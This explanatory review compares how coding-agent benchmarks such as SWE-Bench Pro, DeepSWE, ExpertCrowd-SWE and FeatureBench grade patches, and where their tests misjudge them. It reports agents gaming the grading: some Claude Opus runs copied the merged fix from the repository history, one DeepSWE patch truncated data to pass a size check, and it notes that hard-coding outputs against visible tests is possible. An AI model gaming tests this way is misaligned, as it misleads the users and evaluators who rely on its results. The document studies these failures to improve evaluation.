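2. Run the inherited tests on this variant. They all pass, so none of them checks the `urlize()` part of the fix.
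3. Give a model, GPT-5-mini, the reference patch and the variant, and ask for a test that tells them apart. The model writes one that sends a web address through both functions and checks the final link.
4. Confirm that the reference patch passes the new test and the variant fails it.

Trae's patch also fails the new test. The rejection is fair because `urlize()` handled escaped text correctly before the patch, and a programmer could preserve that behavior in many ways.

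In 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (77%), at least one altered version of the reference patch passed all the inherited tests. This shows how many tasks have gaps in their tests, but agents may never make the mistakes in those altered patches. Li and colleagues kept 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, and these lowered the scores of the top ten systems by 4.2 to 9.0 points. They also ran UTBoost with the same model on the same patches. PROBE's tests rejected 329 patches and UTBoost's rejected 129, but only 14 patches failed both sets, so each method must be missing many of the faults that the other finds.

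The PROBE and SWE-ABS studies have several systems in common. The five with the highest original scores compare as follows:

| System | Inherited tests | With UTBoost, rerun by Li and colleagues | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
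| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

SWE-ABS lowers scores by about twice as many points as PROBE does. Either PROBE's tests miss many wrong patches or SWE-ABS's tests reject some valid ones, and probably both.

### New tests that copy the reference patch

A model given the reference patch while writing tests can easily turn that patch's arbitrary choices into requirements. In pytest-7205, for example, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display binary data as text. The reference patch converts the data safely and shortens the result to at most 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a length, and the conversion function's default is 240. One of the tests SWE-ABS added required output of no more than 42 characters, so it would reject a patch that stopped the crash but kept the default.

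SWE-ABS has two automatic safeguards against this. In the first, the revision step, the model checks its own tests for exact error messages, unnecessary ordering and similar details. For one astropy task, it replaced a check for the full error message with a check for a few key phrases, including "first column". The new check is looser, but a patch with a differently worded error could still fail.

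The second safeguard uses patches that the judges consider equivalent to the reference. If one of them fails, the model loosens the test. But the model was asked for wrong patches, so it produces equivalent ones only by accident, and they may be nearly identical to the reference. In Yu and colleagues' example, the only difference is a missing comment. Such a patch can't show whether the tests would accept a different design.

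Yu and colleagues then inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 whose new tests still copied the reference patch, and corrected those tests. Excluding these tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35), but they had no category for valid patches that were wrongly rejected.

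One of their main examples is debatable. In django-10973, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The reference patch converts the password to text first. A new test that uses a number as the password rejected 25 patches that lacked this conversion. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a maintainer might consider those patches good enough.

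PROBE checks for copying by rewriting the reference patch without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. A new test that fails on a rewritten version must depend on how the code looks, so PROBE discards it. A model also screens the remaining tests for details specific to the reference patch. Together these checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. The rewriting catches dependence on names and structure, but a test for the 42-character limit would still pass because every rewritten version would produce 42 characters, so only the model's screening could catch it. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the 329 rejections and found at most one doubtful.

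UTBoost relies on two human reviewers. Wang and colleagues also rely on human reviewers, but let them leave a case undecided. The reviewers did so for two thirds of the sample, which casts some doubt on studies that sort nearly every rejection into right or wrong. But Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, looks for any difference between patches, so it should find more ambiguous cases than a tool that tries to test whether the issue is fixed.

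A more direct check would be to have programmers write a second valid fix for a sample of tasks without seeing the reference patch. Any new test that rejected one of those fixes should be reviewed.

### SWE-Bench Pro: adding details to the description

Another way to deal with a test that depends on arbitrary details is to give the solver those details. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including 276 tasks from private code bought from startups. The changes are larger than those in SWE-bench, with reference patches that average 107 lines across four files. Many tasks began as commits with hardly any explanation, so people had to write most of the description.

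SWE-Bench Pro added three things to its tasks. The first was a problem statement written like an ordinary issue. One commit message mentioned only that contacts could now be imported in the vCard 4.0 format, and the rewritten issue describes the failure, the steps to reproduce it and the expected behaviour. The second was a list of requirements based on the reference patch and the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, the requirements include that message. The third, for tasks that need new functions or classes, was an interface list with their names, locations, inputs and outputs.

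A task from Open Library, a catalogue of books, shows how detailed the task descriptions can be. The problem statement is a request to add Google Books as a backup source of book data. The requirements specify the exact web address format and that a book should be skipped if Google returns more than one match. The interface list gives the name of the function, `fetch_google_book`, and its file. A similar list would have made the pylint task fair, because it would have given solvers the name `get_annotation`, which they could not have guessed.

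Deng and colleagues measured how much these details matter by removing the requirements and interfaces. GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Some of it may also come from models building the wrong thing because they don't know, for example, what to do about multiple matches. The full version measures how well a model follows a detailed specification, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure the ability to resolve ambiguity.

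The tests changed much less. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad, and dropped a task if it had none left. The remaining tests ran "without modification".

This helps explain why OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public tasks broken. Reviewers who only remove tests can't fix low coverage, and a longer list of requirements lowers it further if no test checks the additions. When Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the new tests rejected a patch that had passed the original tests in 97 of them.

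The requirements lists in the descriptions protect valid patches only if their writers notice every arbitrary detail in the tests and copy it correctly. One mistake is enough to fail a careful solver, as in the OpenLibrary task with the wrong number of spaces.

Deng and colleagues ran the tests several times with the reference patch to check that they passed consistently. This finds unstable tests but not tests that are too strict or too weak, because the reference patch passes those consistently too. Incomplete patches and valid alternatives written from the description alone would have been more informative controls.

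## DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE: graders written from the task description

SWE-Bench Pro started with existing tests and added details to the task descriptions until a solver could reasonably pass. For DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE, both published in 2026, engineers instead came up with a new change to a real project, described what it should do, and then wrote tests for that behaviour. Nearly all the tests go through the project's public interface, meaning the functions and commands that its users call, so any patch that works should pass, however it organises the code behind that interface.

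Shi (2026) gives a small example in *DeepSWE*, a conference talk about the benchmark. A function named `runHook` must run code supplied by the user, whether that code finishes at once or has to wait. In one test, the supplied code records the word "sync", and the test checks the record. In another, the code waits ten milliseconds before recording "async", and the test checks that the word is there by the time `runHook` finishes. A patch can use any helper functions, but it fails if it handles only the first kind of code. Shi reports that Claude models often make this mistake when a task requires both.

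The description still has to include the name `runHook`, but a public interface has fewer such names than the code behind it, and a client would usually specify them anyway.

### DeepSWE's tasks and tests

Datacurve, a startup that produces training data for AI models, released DeepSWE in May 2026. The benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, and 106 of the tasks require adding a new feature, according to entrpi's *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an independent guide. The task authors are often maintainers or core contributors of those projects. They never submit their reference patches to them, so a model trained before the release can't have memorised the solutions.

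VentureBeat reports that the descriptions average 2,158 characters, less than half as many as in SWE-Bench Pro, although the reference patches add more than five times as much code (668 lines against 120). In the current version, grading works as follows:

1. The agent works in a container without internet access and commits its changes, which saves them in the repository's history.
2. The grader applies those changes to a fresh copy of the project in a separate container, so that nothing else the agent did can affect the tests.
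3. It runs the project's existing tests to see whether the patch has broken anything.
4. It runs the new tests, which the agent has not seen. The median task has 38 of them.
5. The patch passes only if it passes both sets.

Grading does not use the reference patch. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the documentation that comes with the tasks, describes the patch as an aid for checking tasks by hand.

Datacurve also tried out the tests before finalising each task. It ran agents on the task, used a language model to flag cases the tests might grade incorrectly, and had a person correct the tests, as *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026) explains.

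### Datacurve's comparison with SWE-Bench Pro

To compare its tests with SWE-Bench Pro's, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. It ran ten agent configurations three times on every task, which makes 900 runs per benchmark. A model judge then read what the agent did in each run, along with the final patch, and decided whether the patch solved the task. Datacurve took the judge's decision as the truth and counted every disagreement as an error in the tests:

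| Benchmark | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Both percentages for SWE-Bench Pro's tests, 24% for rejecting correct patches and 8.5% for accepting wrong ones, must be shares of all runs. They add up to 32.5%, which matches VentureBeat's report that the tests gave the wrong verdict in about a third of all runs. If 24% were a share of the correct patches, as VentureBeat's wording suggests, and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%.

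On that reading, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected more than 24% of the correct patches. If half of the runs passed, 41.5% of all runs would have produced correct patches that passed, and another 24% would have produced correct patches that failed. The tests would then have rejected 24 of every 65.5 correct patches, or 37%, and accepted 8.5 of every 34.5 wrong ones, or 25%. For DeepSWE, the percentages correspond to about three false passes and ten false rejections in 900 runs.

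All of this depends on the judge's accuracy, and *When the Ruler Is Wrong* points out that Datacurve had no independent check of it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three model judges on SWE-bench Verified patches from 35 agents and found median false-positive rates of 40% to 66%. If Datacurve's judge accepted wrong patches that often, many of the tests' "false rejections" would be correct.

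General leniency in the judge can't explain the difference between the two benchmarks, though. Most of the models that Datacurve tested fail most DeepSWE tasks, so a lenient judge would often have disagreed with DeepSWE's tests too, but the judge almost never did. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, which also suggests that Datacurve was at least roughly right about that benchmark's tests.

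DeepSWE had an advantage in this comparison because its builders had already used a model to look for patches that the tests misjudged, and had corrected the tests. The audit repeated much of that procedure, so it was likely to find few disagreements. The low figures show that the tests agree with a model's reading of the patches, but the test author and the model may both have missed the same requirement.

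The audit also found that agents could look up the merged fix, because SWE-Bench Pro's containers included each project's full history. The judge flagged more than 12% of the reviewed runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 because the agent had found the fix this way and copied it. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. Better tests would not have caught this, because the copied patch is correct. DeepSWE avoids the problem by including only the version of the project that the agent starts from.

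### Reference patches that fail their own tests

Within a week of the release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran a simpler check by running each task's tests on its own reference patch. At first all 113 failed because the machine lacked a software component the grader needed. After Kim installed it, four reference patches still failed, and each failed again when Kim reran it alone. Those four tasks come from the projects LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

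Kim didn't establish the cause. The tasks could be faulty, the tests could be flaky (passing on some runs and failing on others), or an outside package could have changed since Datacurve built the containers. If all four tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would lose 3.5 percentage points.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a notice from June, is the closest thing to a reply. In it, Datacurve reports fixing "dependency drift" and removing flaky tests from some tasks, which covers two of the three causes Kim had suggested. The update also introduced the separate container for grading. Most scores moved by only a few points, but one configuration of Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the totals how much of that rise came from the corrected tests.

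In November, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Veritas*, 2026) still found four reference patches that did not get full marks on their system and three more whose verdicts changed between runs. They attributed this to the environment rather than the tests and excluded the seven tasks. Either way, a correct patch could fail those tasks on a similar system. Running the reference patches first is an easy way to find out which tasks to exclude.

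### Wrong patches that pass DeepSWE's tests

Zhang and colleagues used the other 106 tasks to look for gaps in the tests. They removed one hunk (a continuous block of changes) from the reference patch, graded what was left, and repeated this for every hunk. In 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks.

Some of the missing hunks may not have mattered for the requested behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues removed single lines instead, incomplete patches got full marks in 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of those the removed line was only a comment or documentation. They therefore report only the figure for hunks. Despite these gaps, they call DeepSWE's tests the strongest of those they examined.

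Agents may never leave out exactly those hunks, so the mistakes they do make also matter. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent compare patches that had already passed with the task description and write tests for requirements the patches may have missed. A new test counts only if the reference patch passes it and the examined patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the description requires the tested behaviour. Across five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, this procedure rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%).

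That percentage covers all five benchmarks, so DeepSWE's own rate could be much lower, but two of the examples come from DeepSWE. In the first, the task was to let users of the programming language ABS assign values to part of a list in steps (every second item, for example), including backwards. One agent's patch copied the values one at a time, so when a program assigns a list to its own reversal, the patch overwrites some values before reading them. The benchmark's tests miss this bug because they only assign values from a separate list.

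The second example is a shortcut solution. The tests check only that one compressed snapshot is smaller than another. When it wasn't, the agent's code cut off the end of the data, leaving a file that no program can decompress, and the patch still passed.

Datacurve's figure of 0.3% false passes is therefore probably too low. Its judge read the patches, and an error like the one in the ABS patch is hard to see without running the code. TestJack may overcount false passes, because a model decides which behaviour the description implies, and a maintainer might not insist on all of it. In a third DeepSWE task, many patches mishandled file names that contained a colon. The description only hinted at that requirement, and Yao, Wang and colleagues treated the unclear requirement as a fault in the description instead of counting the errors against the patches.

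### ExpertCrowd-SWE: weights, blockers and gates

DeepSWE, like SWE-bench, gives no partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit for each task among several criteria. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 tasks, which are based on 87 open-source projects they know well. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference patch changes 471 lines. The engineers may not withhold facts that an agent couldn't find in the repository, or require one particular implementation without signalling it.

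The author of a task also writes its grader. The median grader has ten criteria, with weights that add up to 1. Almost all criteria run the code through its public interface. Ten tasks include criteria that a model judge assesses, but these carry less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight.

Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to score well. There are also gates, preconditions that have no weight of their own, such as leaving the project's existing tests unedited. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, the patch's result on it is *cᵢ* (from 0 to 1), and the cap for that task is *κ*, then the score is

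- 0, if any gate fails
- min(Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, *κ*), if every gate passes but a blocker fails
- Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, otherwise

For example, a task might have four criteria worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The one worth 0.3 is a blocker, and the cap is 0.6.

| What the patch fails | Sum of the weights it earns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The blocker | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The blocker and the criterion worth 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
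| A gate, but no criterion | 1.0 | 0 |

In the third row the cap has no effect because the sum is already below it. A cap takes points only from patches that do well on everything else. (FrontierCode, another benchmark with blockers, sets the score to zero instead.)

Vrdoljak and colleagues found that caps lowered the score in 7.8% of runs and that gates set it to zero in another 2.3%. The rules lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score the most, by 3.7 points, because its patches usually had more credit to lose. The models' ranking did not change.

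A gate can decide the score for a whole task, so a badly written one would seriously distort the results. In a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a job queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as their clearest case of a gate catching behaviour that would score well on ordinary tests. If the gate were wrong, it would have lowered Claude Opus 5.5's benchmark score by up to a full point.

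### Calibration and control patches

A task's container builds only if its grader gives the right score in three cases. The reference patch must score exactly 1 and meet every criterion. The unchanged project and a patch that only adds a comment must each score 0 and fail every criterion. Kim's check on DeepSWE covered only the first case. The other two prevent an agent from getting points for behaviour the project already had.

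Under this rule, "the existing tests still pass" can't be a criterion by itself, because the unchanged project already passes them. To enforce it, an author has to make it a gate or combine it with a check of something new. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates. In the other 86, a patch could break an old feature and still get full credit unless the author included a check for that feature in one of the criteria. DeepSWE, by contrast, runs the existing tests in every task.

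Calibration also misses any mistake that the reference patch and the grader share. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of a different test suite, reports an example in which three models independently produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference had multiplied the figures by a factor that the specification never defined. The researchers found 28 faults in their graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. They had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

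Patches that differ from the reference can expose such faults. Nearly half of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks come with control patches of one or more kinds:

- In 35 tasks there are valid alternatives to the reference patch, which must pass.
- In 30 tasks there are cheats, which must fail. They may edit the tests, recognise the inputs that the tests use, or switch off the feature under test.
- In 42 tasks there are lazy or empty patches, which must score low.

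Of these, the valid alternatives are the most useful for finding tests that are too strict, but 65 tasks don't have one. Those tasks rely on a senior engineer's review, which includes looking at trial runs by a strong model, to guard against false rejections. An alternative is a better check if someone other than the task's author writes it, because the author will probably read the request the same way both times.

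Nobody has yet published error rates for these graders. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge assess a sample of runs, much as Datacurve did. Their controls are more thorough than any described in the SWE-bench or SWE-Bench Pro papers, but a control patch can only reveal faults its author thought of.

### Results for seven models

In October 2026, Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. The ranges in the table show how much a score might change with a different sample of similar tasks.

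| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
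| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The difference between the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once, which suits someone who can make several attempts and check them. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, with more tasks that it fully solved on every attempt.

Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded runs that hit the limit on steps or output and ran those tasks again, which may have helped some models. This happened 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSWE counts a run that times out as a failure, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores.

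### What partial credit adds

Full-credit rates hardly separate the bottom four models, which all score between 1.0% and 3.8%. A rate of 1.0% is five successes in 500 runs, and chance success on one more task could double it. The other 495 runs count as zero, whether the patch met nine criteria out of ten or none. Partial credit counts the criteria that those patches met, and it puts Gemini 3.8 Flash 6.5 points ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.0 points.

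DeepSWE's pass/fail score can hide how close a failed run came to passing. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examines 83 failed runs by one model and finds that 59% of them passed at least 80% of the tests for the new behaviour. In one run, on a task for the web framework FastAPI with 20 listed requirements, the model put two methods in a different place from the one the description gave. As a result, 16 of the 137 tests failed, and DeepSWE scores the run as zero.

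DeepSWE records the fraction of tests that pass, but using this fraction as partial credit would weight each requirement by the number of tests the author happened to write for it. In the FastAPI task, one of the 20 requirements accounts for 12% of the tests. Explicit weights let the author decide how much each requirement is worth, regardless of how many tests it has.

The two kinds of score can also rank models differently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned full credit three times as often as Qwen 3.8 Max, but its average score was slightly lower. The full-credit rate is more relevant to someone who wants to merge a patch without further work. Partial credit is more useful for comparing models that rarely finish a task, or for someone who is willing to complete the work. A patch that scores 0.5 may still need more than half of the original effort to fix, because the weights reflect the author's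 judgement of importance and don't measure the remaining work.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks to be difficult for current frontier models. This leaves room for models to improve, but Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% doesn't estimate how much of an engineer's ordinary work it can do. An agent that handled nearly all ordinary requests could still get that score if the selection had removed the ones it handles well.

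The selection can also affect comparisons between models. A task selected because one model failed it tends to lower that model's score more than other models' scores. Authors tried their tasks on Claude Opus 5, so the newer Claude models may be at a disadvantage if those trials influenced the selection.

It may also account for some of the contrast with DeepSWE. In DeepSWE's current version, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score within 0.9 points of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models span 34.8 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues see this as a sign that their benchmark detects differences that DeepSWE misses. But the two benchmarks also differ in scoring, tasks and the tools they give the agents, so the wider spread doesn't by itself show that ExpertCrowd-SWE's ranking is more accurate.

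Finally, selecting for difficulty favours tasks with faulty graders, as OpenAI found when it audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing. Calibration rules out graders that no patch can satisfy, but a grader that accepts only the reference patch would pass calibration and make its task look very hard. The lowest scores in ExpertCrowd-SWE are on a task for the compiler CirC, where all seven models average between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be that hard, but such similar scores could also mean that the models all read the request the same way and the grader requires something else, as with the currency figures. Grading a second engineer's solution, written from the request alone, could show which explanation is right.

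## Commit0 and FeatureBench: existing project test suites as graders of features and libraries

DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE need engineers to write new tests for every task. A mature project already has hundreds or thousands of tests, which its developers wrote as they built features and fixed bugs. To grade an agent with them, researchers delete some of the project's working code, describe what it did, and ask the agent to write it again. The project's tests then measure how much of the deleted behaviour the agent has restored.

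Tasks of this kind can be much larger than the change a single issue describes, and the deleted code serves as a reference patch. But the tests call the project's functions by name, so whoever builds the task has to give the agent those names.

### Commit0: rebuilding a whole library

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *Commit0* from 54 Python libraries. They deleted the bodies of public functions, which a library's users call, but kept their names and arguments. They completely removed private functions, which only the library itself uses. The agent has to write the missing code so that the library works again.

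Matching code to tests is easy in Commit0 because the whole suite grades the whole library. The agent gets the tests, which it can run while it works, and the library's documentation as a PDF. Its score is the share of tests that pass.

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.3% on Commit0 Lite, a subset of 16 libraries. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, scored 42.95% on the subset and 15.25% on all 54 libraries. In mid-2026, Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed 88.2 as the best result on Lite. The OpenHands team also uses Commit0 for the "greenfield" category (building software from scratch) of its model ranking. Michelini and Neubig report in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude and GPT models lead that category.

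### FeatureBench: removing one feature

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, delete a single feature and leave the rest of the project working. The hard part is deciding which code belongs to the feature. They start from a test file and work backwards:

1. Choose a test file that passes on the finished project. Its tests become the fail-to-pass tests. Five other test files supply the pass-to-pass tests.
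2. Run all of these tests and record which functions call which.
3. Have a language model read the chosen test file and pick out the functions and classes it is meant to test, leaving aside general helpers.
4. Follow the calls from those functions. Keep any function that a pass-to-pass test also uses and delete the others.
5. Check that the pass-to-pass tests still pass, that the feature's own tests now fail, and that restoring the deleted code makes everything pass.
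6. Generate a task description from the deleted code and the tests, with the names, locations, inputs and outputs of the functions the agent has to write.

Experts checked step 3 on 605 imported items. The model found 89% of the items that the experts considered targets, and 81% of its picks were right. A wrong pick can delete code that other features need, and step 5 catches this only if one of the five other files tests those features.

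For FeatureBench, people only write the installation commands, which takes about three minutes per project. FeatureBench needs just a test suite that runs, whereas Commit0 needs good documentation and tests that cover more than 90% of the code. Zhou and colleagues used FeatureBench's method to produce 3,825 environments from 24 Python projects and selected 200 difficult tasks.

In Level 1 tasks, the agent works in the remaining project without the feature's test file. In Level 2 tasks, it gets no project and writes the feature from the description. The published percentages imply 166 tasks at Level 1 and 34 at Level 2. The average Level 1 reference patch has 790 lines across about 16 files. The average Level 1 description is 4,818 words long, compared with 195 in SWE-bench.

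Besides the resolve rate, FeatureBench reports a passed rate, which is the average share of fail-to-pass tests that pass. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest resolve rate, 12.5%, and a passed rate of 41.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved at most 11.0%, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

FeatureBench's own leaderboard had newer results by June 2026, for a random subset of 30 tasks:

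| Model | Tests passed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.2% | 6 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 6 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.2% | 14 of 30 |

From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the share of tests passed rose by less than nine percentage points, while the number of resolved tasks more than doubled.

*FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another feature benchmark, is closer to SWE-bench. It collects pull requests that add features to 83 projects and pairs each one with the related unit test files. A feature that developers built over several pull requests doesn't fit this format, but FeatureBench can treat such a feature as one task because the benchmark builds tasks from the code rather than the project's history.

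### Passing most of the tests

Suppose a calendar library has 100 tests, and 80 of them start by calling a function named `parse_date`. One agent rebuilds the library correctly, except that its `parse_date` always returns a date one day late. Those 80 tests fail and the agent scores 20%, although correcting one line would bring it to 100%. Another agent gets `parse_date` right, but its save function writes an empty file, so every appointment is lost. Only three tests check saving, so this agent scores 97%.

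A single error can make every test fail, and a model can pass nearly all the tests without resolving a task. In Commit0, one missing function made every test fail for portalocker, a library for locking files. In FeatureBench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 92.3% of the tests for accelerate when it ran in Claude Code, and none of them when it ran in OpenHands. Zhou and colleagues don't explain that case, but the most common error in this model's failures was a reference to a name that didn't exist, and one such error in a file that every test imports is enough to fail them all. The same model in OpenHands passed 97.9% of the tests for trl, a library for training language models, without resolving any of its tasks.

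A project can also pass some of the tests before the agent changes anything. On the project mypy, six of FeatureBench's seven combinations of model and agent scored exactly 25.0%, which suggests that a quarter of those tests may not need the missing feature. The example configuration in FeatureBench's appendix accepts a task if up to 30% of its fail-to-pass tests pass before the agent writes any code. ExpertCrowd-SWE rules this out by requiring the unchanged project to score zero.

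Counting only complete passes avoids these problems but gets stricter as the suite grows. The effect is largest in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to rebuild 200 command-line programs, including the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 770 hidden tests. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. Real tests tend to fail together, which makes a complete pass more likely, but a program with 10,000 tests is still harder to get completely right than one with 300.

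When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in May 2026, no model had fully rebuilt any of the programs. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), a leaderboard that runs the same tasks, had these results in November:

| Model | Programs with all tests passed | Programs with at least 95% passed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
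| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is only 2.4 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the average share of tests passed, but it fully rebuilt more than three times as many programs. The second gap matters because even one failed test can mean a fundamental flaw, as Yang and colleagues warn.

Code can pass every test and still behave differently from the original, because test suites leave some code untested. An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests, reusing suitable ones from the projects, and Yang and colleagues compared their line coverage with that of the developers' own suites. For the data tool Miller, the generated tests run 85.9% of the lines and the developers' tests run 72.2%. The figures are 61.6% and 64.6% for PHP, and 54.2% and 28.3% for the database tool Atlas. Since the developers' tests don't run most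 of Atlas's code, an agent could get that code wrong and still pass them.

### How much the description has to contain

Commit0 mostly avoids the problem of arbitrary names by leaving them in the skeleton and instructing agents not to change them. The drawback is that the agent makes few design decisions, and Zhou and colleagues compare the task to filling in blanks. FeatureBench deletes the definitions themselves and puts the necessary names and signatures in the description.

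To test whether that information matters, Zhou and colleagues removed it from the 30-task subset. Gemini 3 Pro went from three resolved tasks to one, and GPT-5.1-Codex from six to five. They conclude that clear interfaces are critical. That is plausible, but a combined drop of three tasks is weak evidence. GPT-5.1-Codex's five resolved tasks are also a little surprising, because the tests call functions by name. The model may have inferred the names from the surrounding project or memorized them in training.

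An agent that starts with an empty folder and hidden tests needs far more information. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) had agents rebuild 104 Python libraries, each from a single document, and graded the results with the libraries' original tests. The task is impossible if the document leaves out a function that the tests call, so annotators used a program to list every class and function in the library, then described each one. They also included the file layout. The documents average about 18,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a senior engineer still had to review the failures in trial runs to find faults in the documents.

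*Doc2Feat-Bench* (2025), formerly called NoCode-bench, has 634 feature additions found through release notes. It gives the agent the developers' own changes to the project's documentation as the specification. This is closer to how people ask for features, but user documentation can easily omit a detail that a test depends on.

Tests that run the program from outside rely on fewer names. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) has agents translate a whole project into another programming language, with the original source code as the specification. Its tests use only the project's standard system interfaces, so they work on both versions. ProgramBench withholds the source and gives the agent the compiled program and its user documentation. The agent can run the program to see how it handles an input. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation.

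This works well for command-line programs, whose users see only the input and output. A Python library's users write code that calls its functions, so a rebuilt library with different function names would break their programs. Tests for a library can therefore fairly require specific public names, as long as the agent has access to those names.

### Visible and hidden tests

Commit0 lets agents run the tests that determine their score, so an agent doesn't have to judge whether the library is complete, as *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) points out. The agent can also write code that passes the tests but fails on most other inputs. If the tests call a function with only three inputs, a patch that hard-codes the three expected outputs will pass.

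FeatureBench and NL2Repo-Bench normally hide their tests, but both teams also tried showing them:

| Benchmark and model | Complete passes, tests hidden | Complete passes, tests visible |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureBench subset, Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| FeatureBench subset, GPT-5.1-Codex | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 104 | 18 of 104 |

On NL2Repo-Bench, the average share of tests passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%. Scores from visible and hidden suites clearly aren't comparable.

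The reason for such large gains is less clear. The tests may supply facts that the description lacks, or help agents find their own bugs, and some of the extra passes may come from code fitted to the tests. In one FeatureBench experiment, a senior engineer revised the 30 descriptions by hand, after which GPT-5.1-Codex solved one more task and Gemini 3 Pro solved no more. This is evidence against missing facts as the main reason, though the engineer could have overlooked the same details as the automatic process. Showing agents half of the suite and grading them on the other half would be a simple way to measure fitting, because a patch that only fits the visible tests would do much worse on the hidden ones.

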